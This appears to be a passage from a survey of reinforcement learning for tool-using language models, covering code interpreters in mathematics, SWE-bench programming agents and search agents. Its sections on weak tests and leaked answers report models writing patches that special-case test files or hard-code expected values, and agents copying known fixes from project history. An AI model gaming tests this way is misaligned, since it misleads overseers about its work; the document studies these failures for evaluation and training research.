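Other experiments better separate the effect of training from the effect of having the tool. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on automatically generated combinatorial problems. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a Python tool raised its accuracy from 18.5% to 70.5% without additional training. Anthropic may already have trained the model to use such tools, but the comparison still shows how much an interpreter helps a capable model.

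To isolate the effect of training, the trained and untrained models must both have access to the interpreter. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* made this comparison and found that the untrained model overtook the trained one when both had many attempts. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), which trained models on 107 reasoning and planning tasks, similarly warns that training may not overcome the limits of the starting model.

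Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from a search task. They gave an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained by imitation and a version trained by reinforcement learning the same search tool. Each model made 64 attempts at 100 questions that require one search to find out what to search for next:

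| Model | Correct on one attempt | Questions solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 36.3% | 77 |
| Imitation | | 73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81 |

Reinforcement learning slightly reduced accuracy on a single attempt but increased the number of questions that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The net gain of four comes from five questions that only the trained model solved and one that only the untrained model solved. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence of new capability, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, because a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 64.

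The researchers' explanation is that training made the model more likely to use strategies it already had. A solution that was very rare before training could then appear within 64 attempts without being new. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation model did not, while the imitation model solved only one that the other missed.

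In mathematics, the evidence is stronger that the interpreter, rather than training, increases the number of problems a model can solve. Training mainly makes the model use the interpreter successfully more often.

### When the model and the interpreter disagree

A program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing, and if the result is plausible, the model has no sign of the mistake. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* found that such programs can lower accuracy, whereas a program that crashes may help because the error prompts the model to rethink its approach.

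Models also make the opposite mistake of trusting their own reasoning over a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve $y=\tfrac12x^2-9$. With $u=x^2$, the squared distance is $u^2/4-8u+81$, which has its minimum of 17 at $u=16$. The interpreter returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

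Xu and colleagues had a language model examine more than 32,000 attempts by models trained to use an interpreter. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a conflict between the trained model's reasoning and the tool's output. In more than half of these conflicts, the trained model followed its own reasoning. In a separate check of four models on four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors for each pairing of model and problem set involved correct tool output that the model ignored.

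They then tried to correct this without retraining. Their software computes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the model's most likely choice at each token of the program. If the mean is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, it tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning. Setting the threshold too low, so that the model always trusted the output, reduced accuracy.

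Averaged over five tests, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 60.0% for ToRL-7B and from 61.7% to 69.2% for ReTool-32B. About 70% of ReTool's gain comes from solving the equivalent of four more AIME and five more AMC 2023 problems. ReTool started at 53.3% on AIME 2024 in this evaluation, compared with the 67.0% that Feng and colleagues reported, so part of its gain may only make up for a poor baseline. Still, all eight models improved, which suggests that they had not fully learned from outcome rewards when to rely on their tools.

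The prompt may contribute to the distrust. SimpleTIR's prompt, for example, says that the output is "only auxiliary" and that the model may choose not to believe it.

### Searching instead of proving

A model with an interpreter can also search through possible answers instead of deriving one. This is sometimes sound, as in ReTool's problem about four-digit numbers, which a program can solve by trying every possible number.

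Other searches can miss solutions. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model has to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. It turns the problem into an equation and writes a program that looks for a change of sign between the ends of each of two intervals. The program returns 940, which the model gives as its answer. But the sign may not change across an interval that contains two solutions, so the program alone does not prove the count is complete.

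Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call the habit of narrowing the reasoning to what the tool can compute "Tool-Induced Myopia". They tested seven commercial models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems where code helps but is not enough for a full solution. GPT-5 then compared the reasoning in solutions with correct answers. The table shows four of the models and the average for all seven:

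| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Comparisons won by the version without code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average of seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

On average, code improved the answers but slightly weakened the reasoning. Solutions with code also left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those without, although this measure can penalize a valid alternative proof. But for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which gained the most accuracy, the judge preferred the solutions with code.

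The gap generally widened as the number of tool calls increased. Arithmetic errors became less common with code, while unjustified steps and assumptions became more common. The researchers read 70 solutions that their measures had flagged as especially suspicious and found the problem in 54.3% of them. This figure does not estimate how common the problem is across all solutions, because the researchers read only flagged ones.

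An outcome reward does not discourage the same habit in ReTool or ToRL, which are not among these models, because a correct answer found by an incomplete search gets the same reward as one with a proof. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues reduced the problem in GPT-4.1 by training it to prefer solutions that use code to support an argument. The judge preferred the new model's reasoning to that of the original model with code in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.6%. Telling the original model to treat code output as a hint also improved its reasoning but lowered its accuracy to 25.1%.

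## Training on programming tasks

In a programming task, the program itself is the answer, whereas ReTool's programs for competition problems are intermediate steps and the reward depends on the final number. Many programs can be correct, so trainers usually run tests instead of comparing the code with a reference solution. A test is a short program that calls the new code and checks the result. The tools also differ, and typically include a terminal, a file editor and a way to run tests. A single attempt can last a hundred turns.

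### Learning from failed tests

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models on CodeContests, a collection of about 13,000 competitive programming problems. The model writes a program, and the software runs it on a few public tests. If a test fails, the model reads the error or the wrong output and tries again, up to three programs in all. The reward is +1 if the last program passes every test, including private tests the model never sees, and −1 otherwise, with a deduction of 0.2 for any response without valid code.

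The private tests prevent the model from earning the reward by copying the public tests' expected outputs from the feedback into its next program.

Gehring and colleagues compared this procedure with writing three programs independently and submitting one of them:

| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three programs with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
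| 8 billion, after | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion, before | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion, after | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback hardly helped, and the models often resubmitted the same program despite the error message. Supervised training on successful attempts didn't fix this, and the larger model scored 27.2% with feedback afterward.

To check whether the trained models used the feedback, the researchers replaced it with feedback on a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs, which is better evidence that they had learned to repair code than ReTool's count of words like "wait". But their chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts fell only slightly, so part of the gain comes from trying more varied programs.

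The gain also shrank when the models had more attempts. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, the larger model improved only from 50.3% to 54.5%. As in mathematics, training mostly raised the chance of success on each attempt.

### Working in a repository

Most software consists of many files that depend on each other, unlike a competition program, which fits on a page. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real issues, or problem reports, from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets the issue and the project's files, and has to edit the files to resolve the issue. Hidden tests check that the edits fix the fault and don't break anything that worked before. Most of the tasks are small. Epoch AI reports that annotators expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour.

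Running a project's tests requires a working installation, and setting up thousands of installations is laborious. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided this by never running the code during training. They gave the model an issue and the full text of the relevant files, and compared its patch with the one the project's developers had accepted. The reward was the textual similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1, or −1 for a badly formatted answer. Rewarding only exact matches worked worse, because the model almost never produced one.

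Textual similarity is a crude measure of correctness, as with DeepTool's reward, and it discourages valid fixes that differ from the developers' own. Even so, the trained Llama-3.3-70B solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when the software generated 500 patches per issue and used tests written by the model to help choose one. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6%.

Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. When the model received the right files and made one attempt, reinforcement learning raised its score from 5.4% to 34.8%. But the original model had formatted only 12.2% of its answers correctly. It solved 44% of the issues where it got the format right, compared with 36% for the trained model. Those issues may have been easier than average, so the comparison doesn't show that training made the model worse. A model trained by imitation on the same issues formatted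 its answers as well as the reinforcement learning model did and scored 29.6%, so about five points is a safer estimate of what reinforcement learning added.

*DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project of Together AI and the Agentica team, trained Qwen3-32B to use four tools: a terminal, a search command, a file editor and a command to submit its work. The model received a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Training used 4,500 tasks from a collection called R2E-Gym and took six days on 64 GPUs. Each training step ran 512 separate containers, one for each attempt. The load eventually crashed the container software, so the team had to spread the work over many machines. Zhang and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder used 20,000 environments in parallel.

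DeepSWE's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% in 200 training steps. The 42.2% comes from a single attempt per issue, while SWE-RL's 41.0% comes from choosing among 500 patches. Choosing among 16 attempts raised DeepSWE's accuracy to 59%. The two systems also started from different models, so comparing their scores does not isolate the benefit of running tests.

DeepSWE excludes attempts from training if they reach the length, step or time limit, even when their patch passes the tests. The team had noticed that a model may find the right patch early and then edit unrelated files. Rewarding the whole attempt would reinforce those edits too. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, this filter prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

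The team also tried two other task collections, SWE-Smith and SWE-Gym, with little success. Often, every attempt at a task failed, so GRPO had no successful attempts to compare with the failed ones.

### A small model trained on one machine

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent open system in detail. The system trains Qwen3.5-4B on one machine with eight GPUs. Six generate attempts and two update the model. The model has a terminal and a command that replaces text in a file, and each attempt is limited to 100 turns and 131,072 tokens.

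They first tested the training loop on 160 tasks that the model had solved at least once in four attempts. A sound loop should eventually master such a small set. The first version did not, so they repaired it in stages:

| Training loop (each row adds to the one above) | Success on the 160 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| An existing open recipe | rises to about 70%, then collapses by the 11th pass |
| No reward for invalid, repeated or unfinished work | levels off at 74.5%, starts to collapse at the 42nd pass |
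| Check the raw text of every tool call | about 80%, with a peak of 87.3% |
| Corrected software for generating attempts | 95.8% after 200 passes |

Checking the raw text helps because the software that reads tool calls often repairs a malformed call and runs it. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces the malformed text.

Most of the corrections in the last set kept the generated attempts consistent with the model in training. In one case, a GPU was handling 186 requests while others had 8 each, and its attempts finished so late that the software discarded them. Spreading the requests more evenly cut discarded attempts from 27 to 0.8 per update and almost halved the time per update.

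The team then trained the model on 3,606 unmodified R2E-Gym tasks, and separately on 7,500 tasks that they had selected from three collections and partly rewritten. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, and its second version repairs many of the original tasks:

| Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 47.4% | 25.0% | 37.9% |
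| Trained on unmodified tasks | 62.0% | 38.3% | 60.5% |
| Trained on selected tasks | 65.0% | 38.3% | 59.7% |

Training on the unmodified tasks produced most of the gain. Selecting tasks added three points on SWE-bench Verified but nothing on either version of SWE-bench Pro. The team also used SWE-bench Verified to choose which saved copy of the model to keep, which tends to inflate the score on that test.

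*FrogNano* (2026), from Microsoft Research, reached 61.5% with the same starting model by generating new tasks during training and matching their difficulty to the model's current ability. Arctic-SWE reached the same score by training on existing tasks, with about a sixth as many attempts, so a carefully built training loop can improve a model as much as a more elaborate source of data.

In the longer run on selected tasks, the training reward also failed to reflect a decline in the model's performance. To save computation, the software retired a task once all eight attempts at it had succeeded, and counted it as solved from then on. The model succeeded in about 95% of its attempts at retired tasks at step 350, but only about 85% at step 500. Its accuracy on SWE-bench Verified fell by 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak, while the training reward barely moved. A model with 9 billion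 parameters did not show this forgetting. Trainers who retire tasks should periodically retest a sample of them.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A test suite checks only the cases someone thought to include. Developers usually write tests to confirm a particular fix, not to rule out every wrong one, so a faulty patch may pass.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write such patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A patch counted as a success if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix on some input, though that difference need not be an error. One patch looked for the names of the test's files and changed the program's behaviour only for those. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference appeared on an input described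 in the issue in only 21.8% of the tasks. Rajan instructed the models to cheat, so these rates measure what the tests allow, not how often a model would cheat unprompted.

Wrong patches end up in real training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions from the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to imitate attempts that had passed their tests. Language models reviewed the evidence and judged 6.9% of the solutions incorrect. One of these checked for the random numbers that the test would use and returned prepared answers from a table. No human checked the verdicts, and the share judged incorrect ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across different reviews.

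Liu and colleagues tested whether weak tests harm training. In their pool of 17,861 tasks, they found 5,351 where a plausible but wrong patch, written from the issue alone, earned the full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these and trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones:

| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
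| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | at most 55.5% through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |

The run with the original tests seemed to learn faster but did worse on new tasks. Some of its apparent progress must have come from patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Training with the stronger tests gave better results at every step the researchers compared, although each condition seems to have had only one run. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection of tasks, because every task in this experiment started with weak tests.

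In a contrasting experiment that Rajan mentions, training with leaky tests on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points. Weak tests may matter less for short programs, where a correct solution is often as easy to write as a deceptive one.

Tests can also be too strict. Liu and colleagues found 1,233 tasks whose tests required behaviour that the issue never mentioned. A model that solves the stated problem then gets no reward, and it can only learn to guess the unstated requirements. The team kept these tasks but added the missing requirements to the issues.

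### Finding the answer instead of writing it

Repository benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed, so an agent with a terminal may be able to find the fix in the project's version history or on the web instead of solving the task.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) lists several leaks of this kind in open training environments. SWE-Gym exposed the official fix through the project's history, and another collection returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. The Avalon-M1 team audited its environments before training but merged 305 fixes to them during the run, as the models found new ways to earn reward. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which learning to exploit coding rewards led to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage.

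The same leaks inflate benchmark scores. In June 2026, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examined how coding agents behaved on SWE-bench Pro for the software company Cursor. In 63% of the successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, the model had retrieved the known fix. Jain then removed the project's history and restricted internet access:

| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup |
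| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest setting | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark, the restrictions lowered scores by 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 7.5 for Composer 2.5 and less than one for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models seem better at finding the leaks, though GPT models generally had smaller losses, with none of those listed losing more than 3.8 points on Multilingual. All of these models had many kinds of training, so one cannot attribute the losses to test-based rewards alone.

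Liu and colleagues found the same problem with Qwen3.8-27B, which cheated in 19 of 60 trials when both routes were open and in none when they were closed.

Looking up a fix would often be sensible in ordinary work, but here the score is supposed to measure whether the model can write the fix itself. Allowing lookups in training would also reward the model for finding answers instead of debugging.

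### Where repository benchmarks stand

SWE-bench Verified still works for comparing small open models, but it no longer reliably separates the strongest models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later. It had audited Pro after the best scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, while others accept incomplete work. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects'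 histories.

The maintainers have since repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. This helped, but Rajan still found that 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version accept a wrong patch.

Scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. Morph, a software vendor, lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the best result on Scale AI's uniform setup is 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. These are different models, so the setup may not explain the whole gap. The useful way to judge a training method is to compare the same model before and after training, in a sealed environment with the same tools.

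### Does training in mathematics help with programming?

Mathematics and programming both require step-by-step reasoning, so training in one might help with the other. Most direct tests of this use models that reason in text alone, without a code interpreter.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, code or both. The mathematics average covers three tests, and the coding average covers HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises:

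| Training of the base model | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.5% | 67.5% |
| Mathematics | 47.5% | 64.2% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% |
| Both | 47.2% | 75.1% |

The coding average fell in all six versions of the mathematics training, which used different data and starting models. Code training slightly reduced the base model's mathematics score but mostly helped the instruction-tuned model, which rose from 69.0% to 72.0% on MATH500. Training on both subjects kept nearly all the gain in each. Larger systems also mix tasks, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained on both code and search.

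The fall in coding scores may be partly due to the format of the answers. In one of the mathematics runs, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. A general loss of programming ability should have lowered both. MBPP scores also depend heavily on the prompt's format. A model that the team had trained on logic puzzles scored between 3.0% and 64.4% on MBPP when only the format changed.

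Answer format also explains much of an apparent gain in mathematics from training on programming. Llama's score on MATH rose from 63.2% to 73.7% after SWE-RL's training on software issues. But when Wei and colleagues also accepted answers in a second format, the original model scored 70.9%, which leaves a gain of 2.8 points.

Mathematics training did help with judging code. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to pick a correct solution from several candidates. They trained one version on mathematics and another on code, then had each choose among eight solutions:

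| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% | 38.3% | 34.7% |
| Choosing mathematics solutions | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Choosing programs | 57.1% | 44.6% | 36.8% |

On programming problems, the model trained on mathematics gained about four fifths as much as the one trained on code. On mathematics tests, the code-trained model gained about half as much as the mathematics-trained one on AIME 2024, a smaller fraction on AIME 2025, and nothing on HMMT 2025.

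Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that unit tests give a noisier training signal than checking a mathematical answer. A buggy program can pass a short list of tests, and a correct one can fail because of a formatting problem. Models may therefore learn to compare solutions better from mathematics, even if they will later compare programs. A model choosing a solution also only has to answer with a number, so it can apply what it has learned about checking reasoning without writing code in an unfamiliar format.

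## Training a model to search

The training loop for search follows the same steps as the loop for code. The model writes a query between search tags, and the software sends it to a search engine and pastes the results into the text. The model then either searches again or gives its final answer.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of what researchers call a multi-hop question, where the model has to find one fact before it can look up the next. The question is in which city and state the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The model searches for the perfume and finds that the singer is Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. After one more, unnecessary search, it gives the correct answer. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search tool misidentifies the singer as Beyoncé and answers "Houston".

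### Search-R1 and R1-Searcher

Both of these systems date from March 2025. Search-R1 uses a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, and each query returns three passages. The model can take at most four actions per question. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. There is no cold start. Jin and colleagues trained on two sets of questions and tested on seven, with these averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

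| Method | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Answer from memory, no training | 18.1% |
| Model decides when to search, no training | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One automatic search per question, no training | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

Jin and colleagues describe the gain over automatic search as 41%, a relative figure that corresponds to 12.7 percentage points. Better searching may not explain all of it. Reinforcement learning without search also gained 9.5 points over answering from memory, perhaps partly because the model learned to give the short answers that exact matching requires. A model trained to answer after one automatic search would be a better comparison.

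Search-R1 also tests the effect of loss masking, which ReTool and ToRL do not. Including the retrieved text in the loss lowered the average from 43.1% to 34.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.3% to 26.2% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Masking may matter more for search than for mathematics, because a search result can add hundreds of tokens to the trajectory, while a program often prints a single number.

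These results are good evidence that the training recipe transfers to search, since the loop, the masking and the outcome reward all worked with little change. Jin and colleagues did not first train the model with an interpreter, so the results are not evidence that skills learned with code tools also transfer.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) began training with a short stage that rewarded searching itself. On 350 questions, the model received half a point for searching at least once and half a point for using the correct format, whether or not its answer was right. Without this stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stopped searching and answered from memory, much as thinking models tend to ignore an interpreter. The main stage rewarded correct answers and subtracted 2 points for format errors, such as the model writing its own "retrieved" documents without sending a query.

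R1-Searcher also worked well outside the Qwen family. The untrained Llama model, given one automatic search, answered 21.6% of the questions in Bamboogle and 9.8% of those in MuSiQue, two multi-hop sets that Song and colleagues did not use for training. After training, it answered 54.4% and 28.2%. The evidence that the method works on other models is therefore stronger for search than for mathematics with an interpreter.

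### How search results differ from code output

A sensible search query may return nothing useful, whereas a correct program always gives the right result. Retrieving more text does not reliably solve this problem. When Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages per search, the average score was 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. They suggest that one passage often misses the needed fact, while five include more irrelevant text, which may also make the model less likely to use search results.

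A failed search also produces no error message. In one of Search-R1's failures, the model had to name the director of a film that starred Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. It searched for the film twice and got the same passage about Cochran both times. It then guessed that the director was Sam Peckinpah, added his name to the query and received a passage about his career. The model concluded that Peckinpah's *The Wild Bunch* starred both actors and answered "Sam Peckinpah", but the correct answer is Louis King. A code interpreter reports an error when a program uses an undefined name, whereas the search engine returned text about the name the model had guessed, which made the guess look more plausible.

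The model also depends more on the tool in search than in mathematics. It can often solve a mathematics problem in text if the program fails, but it cannot derive an obscure birthplace by reasoning. If the fact is missing from the collection, every attempt is likely to fail, and the question then provides no training signal under GRPO. If the model can already answer from memory, an outcome reward does not favor searching. Training questions therefore need answers that the model can find by searching but cannot produce from memory.

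### Grading answers in words

Exact matching suits AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but when answers are words, it can reject correct ones. One Search-R1 question asks for the title of the first album by the band Weezer. The model found that the album has the same name as the band and is often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer", the actual title, but scored 0 because the reference answer was the nickname. Jin and colleagues list this as a failure to reason about the question, although the grading seems to be at fault.

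R1-Searcher instead rewards the overlap in words between the answer and the reference:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer}+\text{words in reference}}.$$

If the reference answer is "San Francisco, California" and the model answers "San Francisco", the overlap reward is 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8, while exact matching gives 0. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward and tested it on three question sets, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. Average accuracy was 60.6% with the overlap reward and 39.7% with exact matching. The scores on HotpotQA were close, at 65.4% and 62.0%, so nearly all the difference came from the other two sets. Each reward was used in only one training run, so the difference may be due to a problem with the exact-match run.

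They also tried rewarding any answer that contained the reference answer. The average was almost as high, at 59.5%, but the model learned to write long answers with irrelevant information, which gave it more chances to include the right words.

Later systems mostly use a language model as the judge, which can accept different wordings. The judge adds cost, makes its own mistakes, and still relies on the reference answer being right. *Iris* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on two search agents, found an error in BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese test modelled on BrowseComp. The question was which family Sansa Stark married into the second time in *Game of Thrones*. The agent correctly answered "Bolton", but the reference answer was "Lannister", her first husband's family.

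### One wrong query

Song and colleagues give an example question from Bamboogle: when did the last king from Britain's House of Hanover die? The model has to identify the king, William IV, and then find the date of his death, 20 June 1837. The model trained by reinforcement learning did this with one search for each step.

A model trained by imitation instead identified George III from memory as the last of these kings. Its reasoning mentioned George IV but wrongly assigned him to another royal house. It first searched for the date of George III's death and gave the result, 29 January 1820, as its answer.

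After the wrong choice of king, everything seems to go well. The query is clear, the date is true, and the model copies it correctly. The table compares this attempt with the correct one and with a hypothetical attempt that chooses George IV:

| King the model looks up | Date of death | Exact match | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| William IV | 20 June 1837 | 1 | 1 |
| George IV | 26 June 1830 | 0 | 0.33 |
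| George III | 29 January 1820 | 0 | 0 |

Giving George IV's date of death earns the model a third of the reward because he also died in June. This overlap doesn't show whether the model came closer to identifying the right king.

The final score also doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. An attempt that found William IV but misread the year would score 0 under exact matching, the same as the attempt with George III. With whole-trajectory credit, training would then discourage the correct first step as well as the misreading.

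An attempt can contain a wrong step and still receive the full reward. Another of Song and colleagues' examples asks who was president of the United States when Citibank was founded. The answer is James Madison, because the bank was founded in 1812 and he was president from 1809 to 1817. If a model wrongly dated the founding to 1815, it would look up the president for that year, still answer "James Madison" and receive the full reward, so training would reinforce the wrong date as well.

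*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model submit an answer during training, receive its word-overlap score as text and continue searching. With the Hanover question, a score of 0 for "29 January 1820" would give the model a reason to reconsider its choice of king. Each extra submission reduces the final reward, which discourages guessing. In testing, the model gets only one submission and no score, so it has to learn to check its own answer.

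Removing the repeated submissions lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 67.3% on HotpotQA and from 78.9% to 76.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The signal they provide has a modest benefit and is unavailable in real use. *FALCA* and *EG-GRPO*, both from October 2026, instead assign credit to individual steps of a search.

### Writing questions that need several searches

Many ordinary questions are too easy for training a search agent. One Search-R1 example asks whose death helped end the death penalty in Australia and became the subject of a stage play. The model searched for the question almost word for word and immediately found the name, Ronald Ryan. BrowseComp has harder questions, but only 1,266 of them, and researchers need those for testing.

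*WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the training questions. In one method, GPT-4o writes questions about pages found by following links from sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub. The other method starts with a simple question and repeatedly replaces a name with a description found through search. For example, "Where was Britney Spears born?" might become "Where was the singer behind the perfume Curious born?" The perfume's name could then be replaced with "the top-selling fragrance in department stores in 2004". Each replacement is meant to add a search, but the answer remains McComb, Mississippi.

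*EG-GRPO* does this more systematically. It follows a chain of facts from one person, place or thing to the next and hides the names along the way. The length of the chain and the number of hidden names control the difficulty.

If a single name remains in such a question, the model may be able to search for it and skip most of the chain. Iris therefore works backwards from the answer. It takes a web page about the answer, follows its links and has a language model extract the people, places and things on these pages, along with the relations between them. This language model then writes a question that depends on at least a set number of these relations. Finally, it replaces every name with a description that contains neither the name nor an alias, and the answer never appears in the question.

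A question must also pass two checks. A language model must get it wrong from memory, which removes questions that need no search. The same model must then get it right when given the extracted relations, which removes many faulty or ambiguous questions.

Neither check proves that a question needs several searches. A description can be so distinctive that one query finds the answer, even without a name. The model also sees only the extracted relations, so it may miss another answer elsewhere on the web that fits just as well. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to deal with both problems by rewriting each clue so that it needs its own search, and by keeping the evidence for each clue to check that the clues together allow only one answer.

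### A fixed collection or the live web

Search-R1's main run has 500 training steps with 512 attempts each, or 256,000 attempts. At three searches per attempt, that is 768,000 queries, which would be slow and expensive to send to a commercial search engine. Searching a fixed collection through a local index is faster and cheaper, and the same query always returns the same passages. This makes GRPO's comparisons between attempts fairer, since no attempt can fail just because a web page was temporarily unavailable.

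A copy of Wikipedia from 2018 lacks recent facts, and its pages are much more uniform than those on the wider web. A model trained to search it gets no practice with blocked pages or advertising, and little with sources that contradict each other.

There is some evidence that training on Wikipedia prepares a model for the web anyway. Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher on a local copy and then gave it Google for the Bamboogle questions. Its accuracy was 18.2% higher than with the local copy. WebSeer uses Google during training but restricts it to Wikipedia, and gets the full pages from Wikipedia's own service. The table compares its 14-billion-parameter model with the untrained Qwen2.5-14B, which had the same kind of tools:

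| Model and source | Four familiar question sets | Three unfamiliar sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, local Wikipedia | 72.4% | 49.3% |
| Untrained, open web | 77.2% | 51.6% |
| WebSeer, local Wikipedia | 78.9% | 59.1% |
| WebSeer, open web | 82.6% | 57.7% |

On the open web, training gained 5.4 points on the familiar sets and 6.1 on the unfamiliar ones. The gain therefore survived the move from Wikipedia to the web, at least for questions of this type, most of which Wikipedia can answer. On three harder sets, WebSeer averaged 67.2%, compared with 61.3% for the untrained model. (The paper prints 65.3%, but the three scores do not give that average.)

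This training used little computing power. The ICLR 2026 version of *WebSeer* reports 480 GPU hours and the preprint reports 60, which may mean 60 hours on eight GPUs. But the training needed a cold start and a fairly large model. After imitation, all three sizes of Qwen2.5 made far more tool calls, but only the 14-billion-parameter model became more accurate on both HotpotQA and SimpleQA. During reinforcement learning, the two smaller models often produced repetitive text or malformed tool calls. The largest model went from about three calls per HotpotQA question to around ten after imitation, then settled between five and eight after reinforcement learning.

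WebDancer trains models on the open web, with one tool to search and another to visit pages. Before reinforcement learning, a cold start trains the model to imitate solutions from GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ-Plus. When Wu and colleagues skipped the cold start for QwQ-32B, the model solved 5% of the GAIA tasks in three attempts, while their best model solved 64.1%. On a single attempt, the full training raised QwQ-32B from 37.8% to 51.5% and Qwen2.5-7B from 18.4% to 31.0%. But for QwQ-32B, reinforcement learning improved accuracy only marginally over imitation. The WebDancer team suggests that very long attempts with a single reward at the end gave the model too little to learn from.

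The same team noticed that scores fluctuated and attributed much of this to changes in the web, because changing the randomness of the model's output had little effect. This evidence is indirect because they did not repeat the test on saved pages.

Live search also makes the length of attempts less predictable. *Beyond Ten Turns*, by Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), describes ASearcher, which lets attempts run to more than 40 tool calls during training, while many earlier open systems stopped at ten turns or fewer. ASearcher generates attempts and updates the model at the same time, so a slow search delays only its own attempt.

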